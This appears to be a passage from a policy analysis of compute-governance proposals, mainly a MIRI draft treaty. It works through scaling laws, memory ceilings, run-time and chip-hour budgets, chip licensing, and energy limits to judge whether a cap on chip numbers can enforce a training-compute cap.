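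One of the three methods Hoffmann's team used was to fit a formula for the loss to their results, and the published formula implied a different answer, about 70 tokens per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart, refitted the formula and got about 20, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their own fitting software had stopped too early.

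Let M be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training compute is about 6 × M × D, and the rule sets D at 20 × M, so

C = 6 × M × 20M = 120 × M²

The best model size is therefore the square root of C/120. The table gives this size for several compute totals, along with the memory needed at 16 bytes per parameter, excluding working data.

| Training compute, in FLOP | Best size, in parameters | Tokens | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
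|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 146 GB | 2 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 462 GB | 6 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,461 GB | 19 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4,619 GB | 58 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 14,606 GB | 183 |

Sixteen H100s are only three chips short of the memory needed to train a model at MIRI's cap. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, they have little more than a quarter of the memory needed.

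Memory becomes a constraint only after a long run. Sixteen H100s can hold a model of up to 80 billion parameters during training, which is the best size for 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. They take about 18 months to perform that much computation at MIRI's settings, and the best model for any shorter run is smaller, so it fits. With eight H100s, the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, the largest model has 40 billion parameters and memory becomes a constraint after nine months.

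### The cost of training a smaller model

If the best model doesn't fit, the developer can train a smaller one on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the resulting loss as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / M^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first number is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For an 80-billion-parameter model with 10^25 FLOP, the calculation goes as follows:

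1. The number of tokens is 10^25 / (6 × 8 × 10^10), or 20.8 trillion. That is 260 per parameter.
2. The term for model size is 0.078 and the term for data is 0.028, so the loss is 1.923.
3. A run with 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the best size would have 210 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.056 and 0.050, which give the same loss.

The developer spends 10^25 FLOP and gets a model worth 5.3 × 10^24. Other cases show how the waste grows:

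| Parameters | Compute spent, in FLOP | Equivalent run at the best size | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 2 years |
| 60 billion | 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 2 years |
| 80 billion | 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 20 years |
| 60 billion | 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 20 years |
| 80 billion | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 200 years |

At MIRI's cap, the shortage of memory wastes about 1% of the computation, or 7% if a quarter of the memory goes to other uses. According to the formula, no amount of data would let an 80-billion-parameter model match a model of the best size trained with more than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But sixteen H100s could not come near that much computation in a human lifetime. Even with unlimited memory, they would need nearly 11 years to produce a model as good as the one in the third row.

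The estimate of half is rough because it depends heavily on the fitted coefficients. With the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues originally found, the same 80-billion-parameter run would be worth 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a loss of only 11%, though the replication gives good reasons to reject those coefficients. The estimate also extrapolates to 20.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times the largest amount of data in the original experiments, which used models of up to about 16 billion parameters.

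Later work supports the general rule more than any exact number. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling formulas, warns that differences in training setup and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit. At 10^26 FLOP, the best model size could therefore be between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

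Developers also now train somewhat smaller models on more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. The rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Rahman notes that running a model over its lifetime generally takes an amount of compute within a factor of ten of its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 tokens per parameter, and the European Commission's example with 600 million parameters had 60,000. A developer who planned to run the model on the same sixteen chips might choose fewer than 80 billion parameters even if more would fit.

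### Using ordinary server memory

The servers that hold accelerators also have ordinary memory, which is slower for the accelerators to reach. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes methods for offloading, which means moving some of the training data structures to that memory or to fast storage drives.

If the developer offloads the three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, the accelerators hold only 4 bytes per parameter. A 289-billion-parameter model then takes up 1,155 GB and fits in sixteen H100s with some room for working data. The other 3.5 TB go into ordinary memory, about 1.7 TB in each of two servers. That is a lot, but the training server in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, has about 2 TB and uses it to hold about 1.4 TiB (1.5 TB) of offloaded data.

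Offloading slows training because the chips wait for the data to move. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which these transfers took up to half the training time. If they took half, sixteen H100s would perform only 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 20 years. Using that computation to train a model of the best size would give a slightly worse result than training the 80-billion-parameter model that fits without offloading. More efficient transfers would make offloading worthwhile, but at best it would recover the half of the computation that the smaller model wastes, and training would still take 20 years.

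### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need much more memory than ordinary models for the same compute, because the chips must store all the parameters, not just those active for a given token. At 16 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take 10.7 TB, more than eight times the memory of sixteen H100s. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, the number active in DeepSeek-V3, would need about the same compute per token but only 592 GB.

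A developer with sixteen H100s could train a smaller mixture-of-experts model. If the model had 80 billion parameters, with the same share of them active as in DeepSeek-V3, about 4.4 billion would be active for each token. The model would have to process 38 trillion tokens to use up 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 did. Memory and data therefore restrict this design more than they restrict an ordinary model. It is unclear how much quality the developer would lose, because Besiroglu and colleagues' formula describes ordinary models, in which every parameter is active.

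Memory also affects MIRI's separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training existing models, which sixteen H100s can reach in 73 days. The weights (the stored parameters) of the top open models total around 1 TB, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Sixteen H100s could hold and run such a model, but adjusting all of its parameters in the usual way would require about 8 TB if the weights take two bytes per parameter. This makes post-training harder but doesn't reliably prevent it, because a developer who adjusts only a small share of the parameters needs gradients and optimizer values for that share alone.

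### Chips with more memory for their speed

A limit in FLOP/s does not limit memory, and the ratio of memory to speed varies widely between chips. Rahman lists sets of chips that each stay within sixteen H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column divides each set's memory by 16 bytes.

| Chips | Speed, in H100-equivalents | Memory | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Google TPU v6e | 15.8 | 544 GB | 34 billion |
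| 16 Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 80 billion |
| 16 Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 144 billion |
| 26 Huawei Ascend 910C | 15.8 | 3,328 GB | 208 billion |
| 50 Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | 250 billion |

Under the same limit on computing speed, a cluster of A100s can hold a model seven times as large as a cluster of TPU v6e chips can. Fifty A100s have almost enough memory to hold the best model for 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

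The extra memory doesn't get the owner of a single cluster to the cap any sooner. A100s have no fast 8-bit floating-point (FP8) format, so fifty A100s are only half as fast as sixteen H100s using FP8. At 50% utilization, the A100s would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the H100s would take two. In 20 years, the A100s could train a model of the best size with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The H100s would train a model that is too small, but with twice as much compute, and that model would be slightly better.

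### Adding a memory ceiling

Rahman, who works at MIRI, points out that earlier rules and proposals defined cluster size by speed alone. He recommends adding a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, and requiring registration of any cluster that exceeds either limit. The draft treaty now includes this memory limit. Scher and colleagues still consider memory less important than speed, and say the memory limit is there to prevent illicit training across several small clusters. Such clusters can have a high combined speed, so the largest model each one can hold matters more than it does for a cluster working alone. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run of this kind by roughly 50%.

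The ceiling also greatly reduces the computing speed that owners of older chips can keep unmonitored. It cuts their limit from 50 A100s to 16, which together are about as fast as five H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and would need nearly 13 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Owners of H100s would be unaffected, because 16 H100s are exactly at both limits.

Rahman expects little burden on lawful users, since workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 GB stay below the ceiling. Graphics farms would also stay below it, because their chips use a different type of memory. But a university with three old servers of eight A100s each would have to register them, although their combined speed is less than half the treaty's speed limit.

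The ceiling counts only accelerator memory, so a developer can still offload data to ordinary server memory and accept a slower run. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with training across small clusters. If it isn't, he suggests lowering the permitted cluster size.

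## Would a limit on running time make a chip limit effective?

If no developer could train a model for more than a year, sixteen H100s could not reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, even at their full theoretical speed. A time limit would close the gap that a chip limit leaves open. But someone would have to check that small clusters complied, and the chip limit was meant to leave those clusters unmonitored. The checks could be far lighter than those in declared facilities, because an illegal run on so few chips would take up most of their working time, but they would still require a register of chip owners.

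### Fixing the run length

So far, the run length T in the formula has been a guess about how long a developer would keep training. If the law sets a maximum, the regulator no longer has to guess:

N ≤ C / (P × U × T)

The table gives the largest number of H100s for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, with the chips working in FP8.

| Maximum running time | At 50% utilization | At 100% utilization |
|---|---|---|
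| 3 months | 128 | 64 |
| 1 year | 32 | 16 |
| 5 years | 6 | 3 |

No run can exceed 100% utilization, so the limits in the right-hand column guarantee that H100s stay within the compute cap. For a one-year run, the unrounded limit is 16.02 chips, almost exactly MIRI's limit of sixteen. The match is a coincidence, since Scher and colleagues did not derive their number from a run length. The guarantee fails if inspectors count newer chips by their FP16 speed.

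A one-year maximum would barely affect developers, because no run in Epoch AI's list lasted that long. With a three-month maximum, owners could keep 64 chips instead of 16, but the regulator would depend on developers obeying the time limit. A developer who ignored it and ran 64 H100s for two years at 50% utilization would reach 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. With 16 chips, the same violation would only just reach the cap. A regulator who doubts that developers will obey the time limit should keep the chip limit low.

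### Three ways to write the limit

The simplest rule is a maximum calendar length for each run, say one year from the first training step to the last. An employee who knows nothing about utilization can still tell an inspector when the training began. But a calendar limit doesn't depend on how much work the chips do. Suppose a company updates a small translation model for an hour every night on a single H100. After a year the run would have used at most 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of the amount that needs approval under MIRI's draft, but the company would still have to stop it.

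A budget of chip-hours for each model avoids this. At full FP8 speed, one H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 × 3,600, or 7.1 × 10^18, operations an hour, so 10^24 FLOP takes about 140,000 H100-hours. Sixteen chips would use up that budget in a year, eight in two years, and 160 in five weeks. The company with the translation model uses 365 hours a year, so it could continue for more than 300 years before reaching the limit.

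The budget has to be different for each type of chip. A Rubin at its FP4 peak performs almost as many operations in an hour as an H100 does in 18 hours in FP8, so the equivalent budget is about 7,900 Rubin-hours. The budget also depends on the assumed utilization. A budget of 140,000 H100-hours is safe because it is based on 100% utilization, but a developer whose H100s run at the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta achieved could perform only 2 × 10^23 FLOP with that budget, a fifth of what the cap allows.

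The regulator could instead give each owner an annual budget of chip-hours for all uses, so that nobody would have to work out which hours went into which model. But a year has 8,760 hours, so sixteen chips can use at most 140,160 chip-hours in a year. An annual budget of 140,000 chip-hours would reduce their maximum use by about ten hours per chip. The budget would also reset every January, so a two-year run at half the peak speed would still reach the cap.

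An annual budget has the same flaw as a chip limit because operations per year, like FLOP/s, are a rate. To stop a five-year run at full speed, the regulator would have to cut the budget to 28,000 chip-hours a year, which would leave sixteen H100s idle four-fifths of the time. The cut would also restrict an owner who runs a finished chatbot day and night and never trains anything.

Only the budget per model is effective for a run of any length. It is in effect the training cap in another unit. It is also the hardest of the three to check, because an inspector has to know which model each hour went into and what counts as a separate model.

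### What counts as one run

Developers can pause a run and resume it later. If the clock stops during a pause, a calendar limit turns into a limit on hours of use, and the inspector needs a record of every pause. If a pause ends the run, the developer can start a new one from the saved weights with a full allowance. Changes to the model could also reset the allowance. OpenAI altered the partly trained network of OpenAI Five more than twenty times, so if each altered version had counted as a new model, the allowance would have reset about every two weeks.

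The total could instead include all the computation that went into a model's starting weights. Aguirre gives a detailed version of this rule. For any output of an AI system, he counts every computation that could have changed that output, including the preparation of training data. He traces these computations back through earlier models and stops where a person made a significant change to the input.

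Scher and colleagues set separate limits for separate stages. Pre-training may use up to 10^24 FLOP and post-training up to 10^23. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. The two approaches give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing and resuming | No general rule, but a run that a government halts for exceeding a threshold needs approval to resume | All the operations count, whenever the chips perform them |
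| Training onward from existing weights | A post-training run with its own limit | The new operations add to the earlier model's total |
| Training on another model's output | No rule for adding the other model's compute | The training of both models counts |
| Training several models and keeping one | Large searches that adjust parameters count as training runs | Trials that a person rejects do not count |

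The difference matters most for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it can stop large modifications. If MIRI's cap followed Aguirre's accounting, any fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal from the first step, because pre-training alone took the model past the cap. Aguirre avoids this problem because his cap is 10^27 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used a third of one percent of that.

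Separate limits also leave a gap, because the draft applies the post-training limit to each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Sixteen H100s, which reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at MIRI's settings, could add 5 × 10^23 FLOP to one model in a year through five runs, each within the limit. Each run would need approval, and the inspectors might refuse, but the draft gives them no cumulative limit to cite. Adding a sentence that counts all post-training runs on the same model toward one limit would close the gap.

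The chip limit also protects the post-training threshold much less than it protects the main cap. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would stay below 10^23 FLOP only if a time limit ended every post-training run after 36 days. If runs could last up to a year, the owner could keep only one H100.

When a model is trained on another model's output, the chips may do most of the computation before the new model's training begins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a future in which developers spend most of their compute on generating training data and only a small part on adjusting parameters. Generating data adjusts no parameters, so it falls outside the draft's definition of a training run. A chip-hour budget that followed this definition would then miss most of the compute, which Aguirre's rule would include.

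Aguirre's rule leaves rejected trials out of the total only if a person, not a program, rejected them. This is harder to apply to a cluster, because an inspector can count the hours that the chips spent on ten trials but can't observe whether a person or a program rejected nine of them. A regulator who wants a simple check would count all ten and accept that some developers will run out of hours while experimenting.

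### Checking how long the chips have run

An owner can show compliance without explaining every hour, by showing that the unexplained hours are too few for an illegal run. The owner first keeps a register of what the chips have done, and a verifier confirms that it is accurate, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The table applies this to the 140,000 H100-hours that 10^24 FLOP takes at full FP8 speed.

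| Cluster and period | H100-hours available | Hours the owner must explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 1 year | 140,160 | None | 0% |
| 16 H100s, 2 years | 280,320 | 140,000 | 50% |
| 16 H100s, 5 years | 700,800 | 560,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 year | 8,760,000 | 8,620,000 | 98% |

Hours when the chips were off also count as explained if, for example, a power meter confirms them. The share grows with the period because unexplained hours accumulate. If the law had no maximum run length, an owner would have to keep records for as long as the chips existed. With a one-year calendar limit, hours from earlier years could not lawfully be part of a current run, although an owner might break that rule too.

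The verifier can check the register by picking some entries, repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. This requires computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" for rival governments, each of which may suspect the other of hiding flaws in the hardware. A national regulator checking a small company would have less to fear.

Stored copies of the model would make such checks easier. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training. A verifier with the code, the data and two successive snapshots can repeat the training from the first snapshot and check that it produces the second. For a model with 80 billion parameters, a 16-bit snapshot takes up 160 GB, so daily snapshots over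 two years would fill about 117 TB. Repeating the training also requires the optimizer's values, which would increase the storage about sixfold. Snapshots document only the runs an owner has declared, so the verifier still needs the register of hours to rule out a second, undeclared run.

The chip itself could also keep count. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a renewable licence, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. It works as follows:

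1. A regulator issues a digital licence for a set amount of work, such as a number of operations.
2. A meter on the chip records how much of that work the chip has done.
3. When the chip has used up the amount, it shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains a new licence.

The meter could record elapsed time, energy, data sent to memory or multiplications. The preferred measure in a later proposal is clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations in training. For sixteen chips and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, each chip's first licence would cover 6.25 × 10^22 operations, which would take an H100 at least a year.

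A licence of this kind limits all use of the chips, not just training. An owner who runs a chatbot would exhaust it just as one who trains a model would, and the regulator would then have to decide whether to renew it. The meter measures only how long the chips have run, so the regulator would still need the owner's records to learn what they were used for.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare such controls to taxation. A licence resembles payroll tax, which an employer deducts before paying wages, while a review of computing logs resembles a tax audit. They propose using both, because audits can uncover what the preventive controls missed.

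Only parts of these systems appear to exist in 2026. Developers already save their models and keep logs. Many modern accelerators track quantities that a licence could use, and O'Gara and colleagues mention that Intel sells licences to unlock certain functions of its chips. But an ordinary log or counter does little to stop an owner from falsifying it. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent". Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure mechanisms that year and expected development to take two to five more years, so the mechanisms would be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

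Barnett warned in 2026 that governments might not be satisfied even with chips that have monitoring. If they even suspect that someone can defeat the monitoring, they may demand to see everything the chips do or insist that the owner switch them off.

### Does a time limit bring monitoring back?

The main objection to a time limit is that it would require monitoring small clusters, which the chip limit exempts from monitoring. Under MIRI's draft, declared workloads, re-runs and on-site verification apply only in declared facilities. If inspectors extended these measures to every owner of a few H100s, they could enforce the training cap directly and would have little use for a chip limit. Without this monitoring, a developer willing to break the cap would be unlikely to obey a time limit.

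The draft's limits on training runs also apply to small clusters, but it exempts those clusters from inspection and has no other way to check them. At MIRI's settings, a run of more than about a week on sixteen H100s is already illegal without approval. For developers who obey the draft, a one-year maximum would therefore restrict them further only if they had approval to train for longer.

The best reply is that small clusters need far fewer checks than large ones. At MIRI's settings, an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP occupies sixteen H100s for two years. If the owner declares other work for those years, every entry in the register is false, and re-running any one would show that it is false. Even at full theoretical speed, the run takes up half the hours, so if all entries are equally long and the verifier re-runs five at random, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%.

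A thousand H100s could perform the same run in under six days at full speed, or 1.6% of a year. The verifier would have to re-run more than 200 entries to have a 97% chance of picking a false one. So with a chip limit, occasional checks are enough to prevent a small cluster from making up for its size by running longer. The argument is weaker for post-training. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes sixteen H100s a fifth of a year at MIRI's settings, so the same confidence requires 16 checks a year.

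These calculations assume that re-running a false entry always shows it to be false, and that the inspector knows the cluster exists. The second assumption requires a register of owners. Scher and colleagues considered registering all loose chips about as fast as an H100 or faster but decided against it. They expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once the authorities have catalogued the larger clusters, and they rely on informants to reveal new ones. Under their draft, governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

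A register would help even against owners who stay off it. If an inspector finds sixteen H100s in a basement today, the cluster is legal and the inspector still has to prove what it was used for. If registration were required, failing to register would itself be an offence, so the owner would risk punishment from the first day, not just after two years of training.

Privacy is the strongest reason to hesitate. Re-running a sample gives the verifier access to code and data, which may include medical records or trade secrets. The owners would mostly be small companies and universities whose training runs are far below the cap. A meter that reports only the number of operations would reveal much less, but until chips with secure meters are common, a regulator would have to choose between intrusive checks on a few owners and no checks.

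### Counting chips by owner

Several clusters that each stay under the chip limit could contribute to one model. Barnett suggests a memory ceiling and a lower limit for each cluster, and adds that intelligence agencies could look for such operations. He acknowledges that a lower limit would make chip tracking more intrusive.

The problem is smaller if the limit applies to all the chips one owner has. Suppose a company keeps sixteen H100s at each of five sites. Under a limit per site, all five clusters are legal, although together they provide 700,800 chip-hours a year, five times what a run of 10^24 FLOP takes at full speed. MIRI's draft forbids the company to combine them, but an inspector would have to show that the sites were working together. Under a limit per owner, the company's 80 chips exceed the limit whether or not the sites work together.

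Chip records also make it easier to identify owners than buildings. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking the chips themselves because small groups of them are hard to detect from outside. More than 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search of buildings would mostly find equipment used for other work. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and a regulator who traces each chip from the factory finds its buyer. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a worldwide register, records of each transfer and identity checks on customers.

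Counting chips by owner instead of by site would burden some lawful users more. A university with sixteen H100s in each of ten departments would comply with a per-site limit, but would have ten times the number allowed if the same limit applied to each owner. It could move the chips into a declared facility and let the departments use them remotely, as MIRI's draft proposes for clusters above the limit. An annual chip-hour budget could be less restrictive for owners whose chips are often idle, but it would also need a running total of the chip-hours used on each model that carries over from year to year.

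The law would also have to define "owner". A company can hold chips through subsidiaries or rent them from someone else, so the count should cover all the chips a person or company controls. Separate owners who train a model together should count as one owner. An inspector would still have to prove that they were cooperating, but a single company could no longer increase its allowance by renting another building.

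## Would a limit on energy make a chip limit effective?

An energy limit would restrict chips and running time together. At the settings in MIRI's draft, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 390 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, whether a thousand H100s finish it in 12 days or sixteen take two years. But a fixed energy limit would allow about a third more training compute every year as chips become more efficient. Sixteen chips also draw too little power to be noticed from outside, so an inspector would have to put a meter on them.

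### Power is a rate and energy is a total

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total electricity it has used, usually measured in kilowatt-hours. A 1-kilowatt heater uses 1 kilowatt-hour every hour. Power therefore corresponds to FLOP/s, and energy to FLOP.

A limit on power would be another chip limit. If unmonitored sites could draw at most 22 kilowatts, an owner could run about sixteen H100s for any number of years. A limit on energy would end the training run once its total energy use reached the limit.

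To convert a training cap into energy, let W be the power that each chip accounts for, including its share of the server and the building. The other letters have the same meaning as before:

1. The energy of a run is E = N × W × T.
2. Its training compute is C = N × P × U × T.
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels N and T, which leaves E / C = W / (P × U). This is the energy per operation, in joules per FLOP. (One joule is one watt for one second.)
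4. So E = C × joules per FLOP.

The energy limit doesn't depend on the number of chips or the length of the run, but to calculate it the regulator still has to assume a chip speed and a utilization, and also needs the power draw.

### The energy in a capped run

Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, and then by an overhead factor for cooling and other building equipment. Specialised AI data centres had an average overhead factor of 1.14 in 2023. The factor has been falling slowly, so 1.1 is a reasonable value for a newer site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one adds about 1.4 kilowatts (700 × 1.82 × 1.1) to the peak power of a newer site.

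In FP8 at 50% utilization, an H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing 1,400 watts by that speed gives 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP. The table multiplies this by several amounts of training compute to get the energy each requires. The last two columns show the average power needed to use that energy over a short run and a long one.

| Training compute, in FLOP | Energy | Load for a 100-day run | Load for a two-year run |
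|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3.9 MWh | 1.6 kW | 0.2 kW |
| 10^23 | 39 MWh | 16 kW | 2.2 kW |
| 10^24 | 393 MWh | 164 kW | 22 kW |
| 10^25 | 3,930 MWh | 1.6 MW | 224 kW |
| 10^26 | 39,300 MWh | 16 MW | 2.2 MW |

The price of electricity wouldn't stop anyone. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a training run at MIRI's cap would cost about $39,000, less than a tenth of the price of sixteen H100s.

The estimate depends on how efficiently the developer uses the chips. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, the energy per operation rises to 3.5 picojoules, so 393 MWh would be enough for only 4 × 10^23 FLOP. At 100% utilization, the developer could reach 10^24 FLOP with 197 MWh. As with a chip limit, a regulator who wants to guarantee that training stays under the compute cap has to assume the most efficient developer.

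The energy a run needs also depends on the building's cooling. The average overhead for all American data centres is 1.43, and a server room with that overhead would need about 510 MWh for the same run. A limit on energy measured at the building's meter would therefore favour owners with good cooling.

Epoch AI's formula gives peak power, and equipment may draw less on average. If a cluster averaged 80% of its peak while training at the same speed, 393 MWh would be enough for 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than the cap. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak operations per watt do not predict how much energy a chip uses when it serves a finished model to users. A regulator would need measurements from real training runs before setting an energy limit.

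### What a load looks like from outside

Scher and colleagues compare the 700 watts of one H100 to the draw of an average American home. By that comparison, sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw as much as 32 homes, or 19 if the average home draws closer to 1.2 kilowatts. That load would be normal for a small commercial building.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten examine which larger sites would stand out. The table combines their comparisons with a draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. (They use a rounder figure of about 1 kilowatt.)

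| H100s | Load | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | Small commercial buildings |
| 100 | 140 kW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work, of which the US has millions |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and university campuses |

Every cluster in the table uses the same 393 MWh to reach the cap, but only the large ones draw enough power to attract attention. Even a draw of 14 megawatts isn't enough to identify a site as an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. They also cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

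Cooling equipment is a more reliable sign of a large site. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

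Scher and colleagues, who think governments can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, take a similar view of power monitoring. They rate it very useful for checking other countries at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. For domestic searches, they rate it only somewhat useful at those sizes, and they don't list it as useful for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They suggest that inspectors visit places with unusually high power consumption, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

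A developer can also reduce its electrical load by training for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 16 megawatts, which puts it among the largest sites. Over two years, the same run needs 2.2 megawatts, not much more than a large hospital uses. Owners can also generate their own electricity, which keeps the load out of the utility's records. So an energy limit that relied on spotting large loads would miss slow training, just as a chip limit does.

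### How fast the limit loosens

A chip that performs three times as many operations per joule can do three times as much training on the same energy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the energy efficiency of leading systems rose by 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025, with a likely range of 1.25× to 1.43×. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because building overhead was already low. For future systems with unknown chips, Epoch AI assumes slightly slower growth of 1.26× a year.

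Suppose a treaty fixes the limit at 393 MWh. The table shows how much training compute the limit would allow as new chips become available:

| Years after the treaty | FLOP allowed at 1.26× a year | FLOP allowed at 1.34× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The historical trend is for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has sped up shorter formats more, so the limit has probably been loosening faster for a developer who can train in 8-bit or 4-bit.

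Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses an estimate that chips of the present type can't exceed about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. If efficiency improves by 1.34× a year, chips would reach that ceiling in about 18 years.

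A regulator could lower the limit by 25% a year to keep pace with the faster trend. But anyone who kept the same chips would then lose a quarter of their permitted training compute every year. After four years, they could use less than a third of the training compute the cap allows. Universities and small companies, which tend to keep hardware longer, would suffer most.

A separate energy limit for each type of chip would be fairer, but the inspector would then have to identify the chips at every site. A limit on chip-hours would need no more information than that.

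### Cheaper operations on the same chip

Energy per operation varies even on one chip, depending on the number format and data the owner chooses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it by multiplying matrices on Nvidia's A100. Operations on 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, 0.79 picojoules each. Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to make the chip's transistors switch as often as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules each, or about 25 times as much. Most of the difference came from the format, while the values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of almost two. These figures cover only the accelerator, not the server or the building.

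An operator can use this variation to hide work. Suppose the operator declares a job in FP16, which took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation in the experiment. An inspector who sees only the total energy has to accept a claim that each operation used 2.19 picojoules. If each actually used 1.10, the remaining 1.09 picojoules are enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

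Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an inspector with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. The 116% is an upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%. With much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, an inspector could reduce the upper bound to about 6%.

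A developer would gain less than the worst case suggests, since nobody can train a useful model by multiplying zeros. The hidden operations also used 8-bit integers, which are harder to train with than 8-bit floating-point numbers. Still, the same meter reading can correspond to different amounts of compute, so a regulator who wants to enforce a training cap through energy would have to assume that each operation uses little energy and set a low energy limit.

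A chip uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly, because a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage, and the energy per operation falls with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock in their experiment, but they estimate from physics that the energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the range of voltages. A developer willing to wait could therefore do somewhat more training within a fixed energy limit by slowing its chips down. The saving measured at the building's meter would be smaller, because the rest of the server would have to stay on for longer.

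### What researchers have proposed and tested

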